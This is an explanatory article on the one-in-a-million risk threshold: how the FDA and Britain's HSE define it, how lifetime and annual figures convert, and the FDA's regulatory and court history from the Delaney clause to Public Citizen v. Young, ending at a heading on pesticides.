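# The one-in-a-million risk threshold: its origins in regulation and its use for AI catastrophe

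## What a one-in-a-million risk limit measures

Under a one-in-a-million risk limit, a regulator treats a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of some harm as small enough to need little or no further action. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the figure to cancer risk from drug residues in meat, milk and eggs, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, applies it to the risk of death. People now also use the figure when arguing about how small the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) should be.

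*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, a guide for the general public that HSE published in 1988 and revised in 1992, compared one in a million to the chance of picking one particular grain out of a pound of sugar. This makes the size of the number easy to picture, but its meaning for safety is less clear because the FDA and HSE apply it to different quantities. The time periods alone differ by a factor of about seventy.

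### The five parts of a risk figure

Strictly defined, a risk is the probability that a specified bad event will happen within a specified period or result from a specified situation. HSE concluded from this that no single quantity can express a risk. Comparing two risk figures requires knowing the harm, the period, the person at risk, the source of the risk and the kind of estimate for each.

One-in-a-million limits differ in the harm they measure. The FDA's limit, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), is a maximum lifetime risk of cancer, fatal or not. HSE's guideline, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), is a one-in-a-million risk of death per person per year. Counting only deaths leaves out injury and illness, and treats all deaths alike. HSE estimated that someone who dies of a cancer caused by radiation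 typically loses about 15 years of life, against about 35 for someone who dies in an accident, so a fair comparison might multiply the cancer deaths by 15/35, or roughly 0.43. Near chemical plants, HSE has instead used the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose", which is higher than the chance of dying from one.

The FDA's limit covers a lifetime and HSE's covers a year, but some risks are measured per event. HSE's comparison tables list the risk of death from vaccination in England and Wales between 1967 and 1976 as 1 in a million per case. How this compares with a yearly risk of 1 in a million depends on how often a person is vaccinated.

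The main difficulty in deciding whose risk to measure is that an average can hide a much higher risk to some people. HSE called it meaningless to quote a national average risk of, say, one in twenty million for death while hang-gliding, because so few people hang-glide. Its own tables put the risk to those who do at about 1 in 670 a year, some 30,000 times higher. In the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1,510,000 a year in Great Britain, which was below HSE's one-in-a-million level. HSE still enforced gas safety firmly, because some landlords skipped the checks on their heating systems and left their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk than the average.

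HSE usually assesses a hypothetical person who stands in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. For a nuclear site, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, or someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. The FDA starts from a laboratory animal. It works out the concentration in the animal's total diet that corresponds to the limit, assumes that the same concentration in the human diet brings no significant increase in cancer risk, and then corrects for people eating more than just animal products. For residues that do not cause cancer, FDA's *Guideline No. 3* describes the consumer as a 60-kilogram adult who every day eats 300 grams of muscle meat, or a smaller portion of organ meat or fat, plus 1.5 litres of milk and 100 grams of eggs. Few people eat this much of these foods, so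 the assumption errs towards safety.

Both regulators apply the figure to one source at a time, so neither limits a person's total risk. The FDA's limit covers one compound and the substances the animal's body turns it into. HSE's figure is the risk of dying "from some particular cause". Twenty compounds that each just met the FDA's limit would together give a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 50,000, and ten causes at HSE's level would add up to 1 in 100,000 a year. Even a single plant can have more than one source of risk. For people living near a nuclear power station, HSE put the risk from normal operation at generally no more than 1 in a million a year and added the risk from accidents separately.

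Readers most often overlook the last part, the kind of estimate. No laboratory can observe a one-in-a-million cancer risk directly, since that would take millions of animals. The FDA therefore extrapolates down from tests at far higher doses. Under its guideline, it starts with the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the tumour data, which is set high to allow for chance in a small sample. It then assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, unless the company seeking approval can justify another method. If the upper limit at some test dose is a tumour in 10 per cent of the animals, the estimated risk reaches one in a million at a dose 100,000 times smaller. The FDA admits that the mathematics may lack a full biological rationale when nobody knows how the compound causes cancer. The result is an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk at that dose may be far lower.

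HSE also leans towards caution, but more loosely. It attaches no confidence level to its one-in-a-million guideline, and people compare the guideline with both death statistics, like those for gas, and engineering calculations for accidents that have never happened. HSE warned that some of its estimates for major accidents might be up to ten times too high.

| Part of the figure | FDA, under the Code of Federal Regulations | HSE, for one person's risk of death |
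|---|---|---|
| Harm | Cancer, fatal or not | Death |
| Period | A lifetime | One year |
| Person | A consumer of animal products, with a test animal as stand-in | A hypothetical person, for example the most exposed |
| Source | One compound and its residues | One cause or activity |
| Kind of estimate | Upper bound | Generally cautious, with no set confidence level |

### From a lifetime to a year

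The FDA's one-in-a-million figure has always been a lifetime risk, in the current rule, the guideline and the explanation that the agency published with the rule in 1987. Anyone who cites the FDA as a precedent for accepting a risk of one in a million a year loosens its standard about seventyfold.

The arithmetic is short. If a person runs the same small risk *a* every year for 70 years, the chance of suffering the harm at some point is

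1 − (1 − *a*)^70

which for very small risks is almost exactly 70 × *a*. This gives the conversion in both directions:

- A lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000,000, spread evenly over 70 years, is about 1.4 in 100 million a year, or 1 in 70 million.
- An annual risk of 1 in 1,000,000, kept up for 70 years, is about 7 in 100,000 over the lifetime, or roughly 1 in 14,000.

In a country of 70 million people who all live to 70, a source that exposed everyone to exactly the FDA's permitted risk would cause about one cancer a year. At HSE's level, it would cause about 70 deaths a year.

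The factor of 70 in this conversion assumes a 70-year lifetime, which is the convention in American cancer regulation. The FDA's rule does not define the length of a lifetime, and a lifespan of 80 years would make the factor 80. Multiplying by the number of years also works only when the risks are tiny. HSE puts the ordinary background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. At a constant risk of that size, the chance of dying within 70 years is about 50 per cent, whereas simple multiplication would give 70 per cent.

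For harms that take decades to appear, an annual risk figure measures how much one year of exposure adds to a person's risk over the rest of their life. Workers who receive low doses of radiation have practically no added risk of death for the first 10 to 20 years, and the risk peaks 10 to 20 years after their exposure ends. To compare them with workers such as roofers, HSE averaged the total risk over the years of exposure. It estimated that each millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) adds about 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer, so a worker who receives 2 millisieverts a year has an "annual risk" of 1 in 10,000, though hardly any of the resulting deaths would occur in that year. The conversion above spreads such risks evenly over time for convenience.

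The factor of seventy adjusts only for time. The FDA's figure includes cancers that people survive, and it is an upper bound, so the risk of death it allows must be even smaller than the conversion suggests. How much smaller depends on the compound and the quality of the animal data, which is a good reason not to quote one overall ratio between the two standards.

### One person, many people and expected deaths

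The discussion so far has concerned individual risk, the probability that one specified or typical person suffers a stated harm in a stated period. Societal risk is the risk of events that harm many people at once, expressed as a list of how often to expect events of each size. For instance, HSE noted that chemical accidents killing 100 or more people happened about once every four years worldwide. Expected deaths summarize such a list in one number, calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding the results.

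Two factories, each beside a town of 10,000 people, can pose the same individual risk but very different societal risks. The first might emit a fume that gives each resident an independent 1 in a million chance of death each year. The second might emit nothing but have a 1 in a million chance each year of an explosion that would kill the whole town. Residents of both towns would face the same individual risk, and expected deaths in each town would also be the same, at 0.01 a year (10,000 × 1/1,000,000). The first town could expect to lose about one person a century, with a negligible chance of losing everyone in the same year. The second would almost certainly never lose anyone, but any deaths would come from an explosion that killed all 10,000 residents at once.

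HSE used the term "detriment" for a concept close to expected deaths. It meant the total damage from an accident, including lost land, lost plant and political disruption as well as lives, multiplied by the accident's probability. HSE thought a reliable figure for detriment would be very useful to governments, but that nobody had yet agreed on how to calculate one. Even with such a figure, it preferred to keep the full table of outcomes and probabilities beside the total. The two factories, for example, have the same total for lives lost, so only the table distinguishes them. Engineers usually draw the table as a graph called the F-N curve, which plots how often events kill *N* people or more.

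### What a threshold decides

Two regulators could agree on all five parts of a risk figure and still use it to decide different things. A threshold can be the level below which a risk is too small to regulate (*de minimis*). It can be the level below which a risk is still regulated but needs no further reduction. Or it can be the most risk that anyone is allowed to impose on somebody else.

HSE's one in a million is of the middle kind. HSE calls risks below that level "broadly acceptable", but it added that an annual risk of this size is "not altogether negligible", being about the same as the risk of electrocution at home. Its example of a risk that people do treat as negligible was death by lightning, at 1 in 10 million a year. Below one in a million, inspectors do not usually ask for more, but the operator must keep its precautions in place and must still reduce the risk to a level "as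 low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. At sites that handle large quantities of dangerous substances, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* lets an operator whose risks are this low show that it has met this duty by following codes, standards and good practice, provided that these are up to date and relevant to the site.

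HSE sets a separate limit, much higher than one in a million, on the risk that a hazardous activity may impose. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, though both figures are guidelines that leave room for judgement. HSE calls risks between these limits and one in a million a year tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the sake of some benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing them. Describing one in a million a year as the largest risk that Britain lets industry impose on the public therefore understates the limit by a factor of a hundred.

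The FDA's figure has no such band around it. In 1987 the agency described a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million as "insignificant", which is the language of *de minimis*, and it quoted that passage again in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002). Under the present rule, however, the figure no longer justifies allowing residues that an inspector can detect. The FDA calculates the concentration of residue that corresponds to a 1 in a million risk, and a company seeking approval for its drug must supply a test that can confirm residues at that concentration or lower. Any residue the test detects bars approval, even if the calculated risk is well under 1 in a million. The figure therefore sets the minimum sensitivity of the test, which limits the risk from residues that go undetected.

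## How the FDA chose one in a million, 1958 to 1979

The FDA's one-in-a-million figure came from applying a food law that contained no numbers. In 1958 Congress forbade the agency to approve any food additive that causes cancer, in any amount. In 1962 it made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, provided inspectors found "no residue" of the drug in the food. By the early 1970s chemists could detect traces so small that hardly any drug was sure to pass, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the inspectors' tests should be. It settled on a risk of one in a million at its second attempt.

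### The Delaney clause and the DES proviso

The 1958 ban is known as the Delaney clause, after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had chaired a House committee on chemicals in food. It forbids the FDA to approve any "food additive" shown to cause cancer in people or animals (Merrill 1978, *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*). The dose makes no difference, so an additive fails even if it gives rats tumours only in enormous amounts. Congress passed near-identical clauses for colour additives in 1960 and for animal drugs in 1968.

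The case for such a blunt rule was that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, so a regulator had no basis for permitting one. Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, read Congress a statement from the National Cancer Institute that nobody could yet tell how much or how little of a carcinogen it would take to cause cancer in a human being. Rodricks (2019), a scientist who joined the FDA in 1965, recounts this testimony in the memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*. The argument would no longer hold if scientists learned to identify a safe dose, and the statement was limited to what anyone could tell "at this time".

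In November 1959, seventeen days before Thanksgiving, Flemming announced that the FDA had found aminotriazole, a weedkiller that causes thyroid cancer in rats, in some cranberries from Washington and Oregon. He advised shoppers not to buy cranberries if they could not tell where they came from, and sales collapsed. Merrill explains that the Delaney clause did not cover this case, because the law treats pesticide residues on raw crops separately. But officials reasoned in the same way, since they had found a carcinogen in food and had no method for working out whether the amount would cause one cancer, a thousand or none.

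The exception for farm animals became known as the DES proviso, after diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that farmers had used since about 1950 to make livestock grow faster. Under the proviso, as the FDA set it out in the Federal Register (1973), a carcinogenic drug may be given to food animals if it does not harm them and if a government-approved test finds no residue in their meat, milk or eggs. It must also be reasonably certain that farmers will follow the directions on the label.

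In the early 1970s, doctors linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The FDA moved quickly against its use in human medicine but had less power to stop its use in cattle, because the law allowed the drug as long as nobody found any of it in the beef. A 1976 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, described another difficult case, the nitrofurans, a family of animal drugs that the FDA had known since 1965 might cause cancer. The agency proposed in 1971 to withdraw its approval of them, and concluded from further studies in 1973 and 1974 that one was a carcinogen and three others were highly suspect.

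### Why better chemistry made "no residue" unworkable

Every test for a residue has a limit of detection, the lowest concentration it can detect, so a clean result shows only that any residue is below that limit. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) asked of the proviso, "How hard do you have to look?" Congress seems to have assumed, wrongly, that a chemist could confirm that no residue was present.

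This hardly mattered while the tests were crude. As they improved, a drug that was used in the same way and left the same amount of residue in the meat could pass one year and fail the next. The FDA conceded in 1973 that it had set many of its zero limits several years earlier, when tests were much less sensitive.

Rodricks had met the problem in his work on aflatoxin, a mould toxin that contaminates peanuts and is one of the most potent carcinogens known. The FDA had set its limit at roughly the lowest level chemists could detect, first 30 micrograms per kilogram and then, in the early 1970s, 20. By 1972 chemists could detect 2. If the FDA had lowered the limit to match, it would have condemned a very large part of some crops, and it could not have said how many cancers this would prevent.

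A substance's detection limit also doesn't depend on how dangerous it is. A chemist may be able to detect a weak carcinogen at a far lower concentration than a strong one, and the FDA would then be stricter about the weak one. In practice, Rodricks writes, safety was "in the hands of analytical chemists". In the late summer of 1974 he took a three-page memo about this to Leo Friedman, who ran the agency's toxicology division. Friedman had been thinking along the same lines for several years and gave him a thin folder of papers to read.

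For most chemicals, the FDA already had a way to set a limit without waiting for the chemists. Two of its toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh, had published the method between 1949 and 1955. They divided a dose that did not harm animals by a safety factor, commonly 100. This works if a chemical is harmless below some threshold dose. Many cancer researchers doubted that carcinogens had a threshold, and if they have none, dividing by 100 leaves a smaller risk of unknown size.

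### Mantel and Bryan's virtually safe dose

The paper Rodricks found most useful in Friedman's folder was *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), by the biostatistician Nathan Mantel and his colleague W. Ray Bryan at the National Cancer Institute. Mantel and Bryan argued that nobody can work out a safe dose of a carcinogen if safety must be absolute, because no experiment can prove absolute safety. Once a regulator names a permissible risk, however small, it is possible to determine whether a given dose exceeds it. They suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety".

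The animal data that Mantel later showed the FDA seldom went below a lifetime tumour risk of about 1 in 10, so the method starts from what a test can show and extrapolates down, in four steps:

1. Give a group of animals a known dose and count those that develop tumours.
2. Replace the observed tumour rate with its upper 99 per cent confidence limit.
3. Convert that limit into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations below the middle. Statisticians call this scale the probit scale.
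4. Assume that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one more standard deviation down the curve, and keep cutting until the risk reaches the target.

Suppose that 100 animals receive the dose and none develops a tumour. This does not show that the dose is harmless. If the true tumour rate were 4.5 per cent, a test of 100 animals would still have a 1 in 100 chance of finding no tumours, since 0.955 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.01. The upper limit is therefore 4.5 per cent, which lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. A risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The gap is 3.917, so the dose must fall by a factor of

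10^3.917 ≈ 8,300

A target of 1 in a million lies 4.753 standard deviations below the middle, so the gap is 3.058 and the factor is about 1,100.

A larger experiment allows a smaller factor. If 1,000 animals had received the dose without developing a tumour, the upper limit would be 0.46 per cent, and a factor of about 1,000 would be enough to limit the risk to 1 in 100 million.

Most of the result, though, comes from the fourth step. On Mantel and Bryan's line, risk falls slowly at first and then very fast as the dose falls. In the example of 100 animals, a tenth of the tested dose carries a risk of about 1 in 280, a hundredth carries 1 in 9,100 and a thousandth carries 1 in 750,000. On a straight line through zero, the FDA's usual method today, a thousandth of the dose would carry a risk of about 1 in 22,000, which is about 34 times higher. The experiment could not show which line was right.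 The table gives the number by which each method divides the tested dose.

| Target lifetime risk | Mantel-Bryan line | Straight line through zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 110 | 450 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,100 | 45,000 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | about 8,300 | 4,500,000 |

At a risk limit of one in a million, switching from the Mantel-Bryan line to the straight line cuts the permitted dose about fortyfold. Loosening the limit a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold under the Mantel-Bryan line. The regulator therefore has to choose a line as well as a risk limit before it can calculate a permitted dose in milligrams.

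Mantel and Bryan thought their slope of one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose was cautious, because risk falls slowly on a shallow slope and the dose must be cut further to reach a given risk. Radiation researchers had proposed that a hit by one particle could be enough to start the damage, and Mantel and Bryan noted that this "single-hit" model would imply higher risks at very low doses than their own rule. At such doses, the single-hit model is effectively the straight-line model.

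Mantel and Bryan's summary calls their definition of virtual safety arbitrary, the confidence level arbitrarily high and the slope arbitrarily shallow. They wrote that the definitions might change with circumstances, and they cited no earlier authority for 1 in 100 million. Mantel reportedly said years later that "we just pulled it out of a hat", but the only source for this is a 1991 paper by Kelly on the "myth" of the one-in-a-million standard. The remark is second-hand and adds little to what he and Bryan had already published. Their own word, "arbitrary", is also fairer to them, because they were showing how the calculation would work once somebody had picked a number, and they left others free to pick a different one.

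### The 1973 proposal: 1 in 100 million

The FDA proposed using the method on 19 July 1973, before Rodricks wrote his memo. Until then, the safety limit had been the smallest amount a chemist could detect. Under the proposal, a risk calculation would determine how sensitive the chemist's test had to be, as it still does under the present rule. If that test detected nothing, the result would count as "no residue".

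The FDA's reasoning closely followed Mantel and Bryan's, and its sentence about absolute safety is almost word for word theirs. The FDA called the result "an arbitrary but conservative level of maximum exposure". The figure of 1 in 100 million appears only in the proposal's explanation, first as an example and then in discussing what would follow if the FDA deemed that risk acceptable. The proposed regulation itself contains no risk figure, so a company reading it would have known which method to use but could not have been sure what level of risk to aim for.

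The FDA also planned to estimate the slope from the experiment, using the lower 90 per cent confidence limit, instead of always assuming a slope of one. This change could matter more than the choice of target. Starting from the same 4.5 per cent, a slope of two would reduce the factor for 1 in 100 million from about 8,300 to about 90. Estimating the slope would also mean assuming that a slope measured at high doses held at doses thousands of times lower, where nobody had any data.

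The FDA would adjust the calculation in two ways to reflect consumers' actual exposure. The animal tests were based on a dose every day for life, but few people eat turkey kidneys daily, so the agency would account for how often people eat each food, using the people who eat it most rather than the average consumer. It would also account for how many animals receive the drug. The agency reasoned that if a disease affects at most 10 per cent of a herd, the chance that a consumer is exposed to the drug every day is at most about 0.1. The calculation could then use a risk of 1 in 10 million for daily exposure and still limit the consumer's actual risk to 1 in 100 million.

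DES is foreign to the animal's body, but animals make hormones such as oestradiol themselves. For these hormones, the FDA proposed to measure natural levels in untreated animals and treat a carcass as suspect if its level was higher than in 99 per cent of those animals. It would not require cancer tests or risk calculations.

Under the proposal, the FDA said it would still adopt any more sensitive test that someone later developed, even if the calculation did not require that sensitivity. A drug could therefore still come off the market because of a new test, without any new evidence of danger.

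### The 1977 rule: 1 in a million

The one-in-a-million figure entered the regulations on 22 February 1977, when the FDA published its final rule on carcinogenic residues in food animals. The rule set it as "the maximum risk to be used in the Mantel-Bryan calculation". The FDA Commissioner considered a risk of that size to be "of insignificant public health concern".

The FDA explained the change most fully two years later. Many commenters on the 1973 proposal had called 1 in 100 million needlessly strict, and the Commissioner agreed that it was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". About 220 million people lived in the United States at the time. If a drug exposed all of them to exactly the permitted risk, a limit of 1 in 100 million would allow roughly one cancer every thirty years, and a limit of 1 in a million about three a year. In effect, the Commissioner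 judged that preventing at most three cancers a year did not justify keeping a useful drug off the market.

To give readers a sense of scale, the FDA mentioned that the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year. That looks like 250 times the 1 in a million risk permitted from residues, but the road figure covers one year and the FDA's limit covers a lifetime. Over 70 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000 comes to about 1 in 58, which is some 17,000 times the limit. The comparison therefore made the limit seem much less strict than it was. It also set recorded deaths against a calculated upper bound that includes cancers people survive. Even a fair comparison could show only that the permitted risk is small next to one people already run, not that anyone should accept a further risk from food.

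The rule did not soften the Delaney clause elsewhere. On 9 March 1977, fifteen days after publishing it, the FDA announced that it would have to ban saccharin, the most popular artificial sweetener, because a Canadian study had found that it caused cancer in rats fed it as several per cent of their diet. People added saccharin to food on purpose, so the "no residue" exception did not apply. The statute let the FDA consider the size of the risk only for carcinogens covered by that exception, and required a ban on saccharin however small the risk. Congress soon passed a law to keep it on sale.

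### Peter Barton Hutt's part

Rodricks credits the figure to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel until 1975. After long discussions with Rodricks and other scientists, Hutt proposed that the agency define a safe dose of a carcinogen like DES as one with a lifetime risk below 1 in a million. He also dropped "virtually" from Mantel and Bryan's term, a "virtually safe" dose. Hutt used to say that the FDA did not permit doses that were only virtually safe, and the remark had a legal basis, because the statute required food to be safe and made no exception for food that was virtually safe.

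This is a participant's recollection, published more than forty years after the events, and one detail does not match the record. Rodricks says Hutt proposed the figure together with a straight-line model, but the 1977 rule used the Mantel-Bryan calculation. Rodricks may have confused two stages of the rule, or Hutt may have favoured a model that the agency adopted only later. Rodricks's account does match the published rule on the number itself.

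The timing is also plausible. Rodricks joined the work on animal drugs after spending several months on aflatoxin in late 1974, and Hutt left the post of general counsel in 1975, so their discussions would have taken place well over a year before the rule came out. The FDA's account mentions only outside comments and the Commissioner's decision. The two versions are compatible, since a general counsel can propose a number that a Commissioner later adopts. But the evidence for Hutt's role is Rodricks's word, whereas the date and the official reasons are recorded in documents from the time. Rodricks says that the choice of a risk level was a matter of policy, not science.

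### The 1979 reproposal and the case for the number

On 20 March 1979 the FDA put the whole rule out for comment again. It kept the figure of 1 in a million and defended it at greater length than before.

The FDA first explained why it needed a figure. Regulators had traditionally relied on safety factors, which produce a "safe" level without an estimate of the risk that remains. For carcinogens, the Commissioner had concluded, the agency had "squarely to face the level of risk". The FDA was now willing to say publicly that food it considered safe might carry some calculable chance of cancer.

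The agency then required that the permitted risk not significantly increase the human risk of cancer and, within that limit, be as high as possible, so that farmers and food producers could use the carcinogenic drugs and additives that Congress had meant to allow. Suggestions from outside the agency had ranged from a lifetime risk of 1 in 20,000 to one of 1 in 100 million, a 5,000-fold difference. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 1 in 20,000 would allow up to about 160 cancers a year in the United States from a single drug.

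Neither requirement leads to a particular number, because both depend on what counts as a significant increase. The FDA nearly admitted this when it wrote that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and that it had taken the more cautious figure in the general interest of protecting health. Taken literally, its second requirement favoured 1 in 10,000 if that risk was also insignificant, but the agency was probably not sure that it was. A drug that everyone consumed at the limit could cause about 300 cancers a year at 1 in 10,000, which is hard to call insignificant, compared with about three at 1 in a million.

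This is a reasonable argument for preferring one of the two figures to the other, but it does not explain why the FDA treated its decision as a choice between only those two round numbers, a hundredfold apart. An official who accepted both requirements could have defended 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 300,000 just as well.

### From Mantel-Bryan to a straight line

By the late 1970s, the extrapolation method had become harder to defend than the one-in-a-million target. Statisticians had proposed several models that fitted the same animal data equally well but gave very different risks at low doses. Several publications had shown that Mantel and Bryan's line could not be relied on to give an upper bound, although its shallow slope was meant to ensure one. New ideas about the biology of cancer also counted against the method. *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (Crump,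 2018) describes a growing realization in that decade that cancer could begin with a mutation in a single cell. If so, a chemical that causes such mutations probably has no safe threshold, and its risk could rise in proportion to the dose from zero upwards.

The FDA therefore switched to linear extrapolation. It did so after February 1977, when its rule still specified Mantel-Bryan, and before the final rule of 1987, which uses the linear method. Rodricks writes in his memoir that, some time after the 1977 rule came out, scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were worried that federal agencies would adopt conflicting methods. He assured them that the FDA had reviewed Mantel-Bryan and several other models and chosen the linear one. He left the agency in 1980, so the FDA probably made the decision in the late 1970s.

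The FDA wrote the Mantel-Bryan procedure into a regulation. Crump believed that no regulator ever used it, which can be true only in the sense that no agency used it to make a decision about an actual product. In late 1974, Rodricks and two FDA statisticians applied it and other methods to aflatoxin, but as an exploration.

The FDA had loosened its risk target a hundredfold since 1973, but the switch to a straight line lowered the permitted dose by more than the looser target raised it. In the example of 100 animals without a tumour, Mantel and Bryan's original method permits 1/8,300 of the tested dose at a risk of 1 in 100 million, and 1/1,100 at 1 in a million. A straight line at 1 in a million permits 1/45,000, or about 1/30,000 with the 95 per cent confidence limit that the FDA now uses. In this example, the permitted dose ended up about four or five times lower than under the method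 on which the 1973 proposal drew.

In 1979, after a long administrative hearing, the FDA ended the use in livestock of DES, the drug that had given the proviso its name. In its decision, published in the Federal Register (1979) on 21 September, the agency found that low levels of DES would appear in the meat of cattle even when farmers used the implants as approved. In one study, some steers still had parts of the implants in them after 120 days, so the implants were presumably still releasing the drug on the day of slaughter. Rodricks recalls that the agency relied partly on these residues failing its new risk criteria, which were then only proposed.

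## How American courts and agencies used the figure after 1979

When the FDA put its residue rule out for comment again in 1979, the one-in-a-million figure still applied only to animal drugs. During the 1980s the agency used it to approve a hair dye and two cosmetic colours, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to keep pesticides on the market. Courts then ruled that neither agency could use it to make exceptions to the Delaney clause, the ban on additives that cause cancer. Officials kept using the figure for longer where the law let them consider the size of a risk, though they seldom treated it as the maximum risk anyone may impose.

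### From animal drugs to packaging and hair dye

In 1977 the FDA moved to ban soft-drink bottles made from an acrylonitrile plastic. Traces of acrylonitrile, which the agency thought probably caused cancer in rats, had passed into drinks from the first design of the bottle. Chemists using a test sensitive to 10 parts per billion found none in drinks from a second design, but the FDA calculated that a little must still be getting through. That made the chemical a "food additive", and the agency believed it had to refuse approval. In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back. It held that the FDA could leave a chemical out of the definition of "food additive" if the amount reaching food was too small to raise any health concern, but it did not specify an amount.

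Richard Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, explained in the Cato Institute article that after *Monsanto*, the FDA could disregard a chemical that it knew was in the food. Under the earlier residue proposal, the agency would not have known whether anything was present below the test's limit of detection.

In 1980 the FDA relied partly on a risk estimate when it decided how the Delaney clause applied to lead acetate, the colouring in Grecian Formula hair dye. Lead acetate causes cancer in animals that eat it, but for colours that people don't swallow, the clause counts a cancer test only if it is "appropriate" for judging that use. The manufacturer tracked radioactive lead through the scalp and found that about half a microgram entered the body per application, compared with the 35 micrograms or more that a person's blood normally contains. The FDA decided that feeding studies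 were not appropriate for this dye because so little lead entered the body and the calculated lifetime cancer risk was well below 1 in a million. It added that such a combination of facts would "rarely, if ever, be presented again".

In the same year, the Supreme Court considered what counts as a significant risk in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air, and the court threw out the new limit because the agency had not first shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. According to the lead opinion, a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well call a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. One in a million is halfway between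 the two on a logarithmic scale, so the opinion did not settle whether it was significant. The water figure is also for a single drink, whereas the petrol figure is for regular exposure. Someone who drank four glasses of that water a day for 70 years would take about 100,000 drinks and run a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000.

The FDA next applied risk estimates to impurities in additives. In the 1960s and 1970s it had generally banned any additive with a carcinogenic impurity, except for lead and arsenic, which contaminate foods so widely that a ban would have removed every additive. In 1982 it announced that the Delaney clause applied only to an additive as a whole. If the whole additive caused no cancer in animals, the agency would estimate the risk from the impurity and decide whether the additive was safe. One reason it gave was that it was now confident it could calculate an upper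 limit on such risks, and it cited its 1979 residue proposal in support. On the same day it approved Green No. 6, a dye with a carcinogenic impurity. Another appeals court accepted the approach in 1984 in *Scott v. FDA*, which concerned Green No. 5. Cooper pointed out, however, that the impurity presumably makes the whole additive slightly carcinogenic, even if an ordinary animal test is too small to show it.

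### The two dyes in *Public Citizen v. Young*

By 1983 the FDA had concluded that six colour additives were themselves carcinogens, so the argument about impurities did not apply. The agency's food safety centre wanted to ban all six. The cosmetics industry's trade association took the matter to the White House budget office and to Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and Cooper found overwhelming evidence that Heckler or her immediate staff overruled the centre. In June 1985 the FDA claimed that the *de minimis* doctrine, under which the law ignores trifles, applied to the Delaney clause itself. Officials had considered and rejected a narrower exception for risks below 1 in 100 million, the figure from the 1973 residue proposal.

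On 7 August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for products applied to the skin. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. Both risks were below 1 in a million, which the agency now described as its general cut-off for an exception to the Delaney clause, though Red No. 19 would not have qualified under the narrower exception.

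The FDA at first claimed an "inherent" authority to overlook trivial risks, rather than arguing that the wording of the clause allowed this (Merrill, 1988, *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*). It relied on an earlier D.C. Circuit ruling that agencies usually have such authority unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had been that rigid.

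They took the estimates as accurate, agreed that the risks were trivial, and repeated some of the trade association's comparisons. A person would run a 1 in a million lifetime risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days, or about 100 peanuts in 70 years. The average male smoker's lifetime risk was more than 200,000 times as high. One of the lawyers for the association was Peter Barton Hutt, whom Rodricks credits with proposing one in a million at the FDA.

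The statute, however, bars the FDA from approving a colour that it finds causes cancer in animals. An adjacent provision requires the FDA to consider exposure and other factors when it assesses other hazards, so Congress had known how to leave room for judgement and had not done so for cancer. The judges also looked at the debates of 1960, when Arthur Flemming had told Congress that his department would return to ask for more authority if scientists ever found a sound way to set safe doses. They reasoned that if Congress would not let the FDA approve a dose on the theory that it was below a safe threshold, it could hardly have meant to allow a dose with a small but real risk.

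The FDA had also argued in 1987 that a dye with a trivial human risk does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even if it gives laboratory animals tumours. The judges rejected this as the same claim in another form.

The court accepted that a strict reading might make people less safe. The law set no zero-risk rule for hazards other than cancer, so a manufacturer that could not use a dye with a 1 in 20 million cancer risk might switch to a poisonous one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other harm. The court thought this was a matter for Congress. The trade association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in January 1988. The government had defended the dyes in the appeals court, but the Justice Department's *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988) opposed a further hearing, and the ruling stood.

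### Pesticides and *Les v. Reilly*

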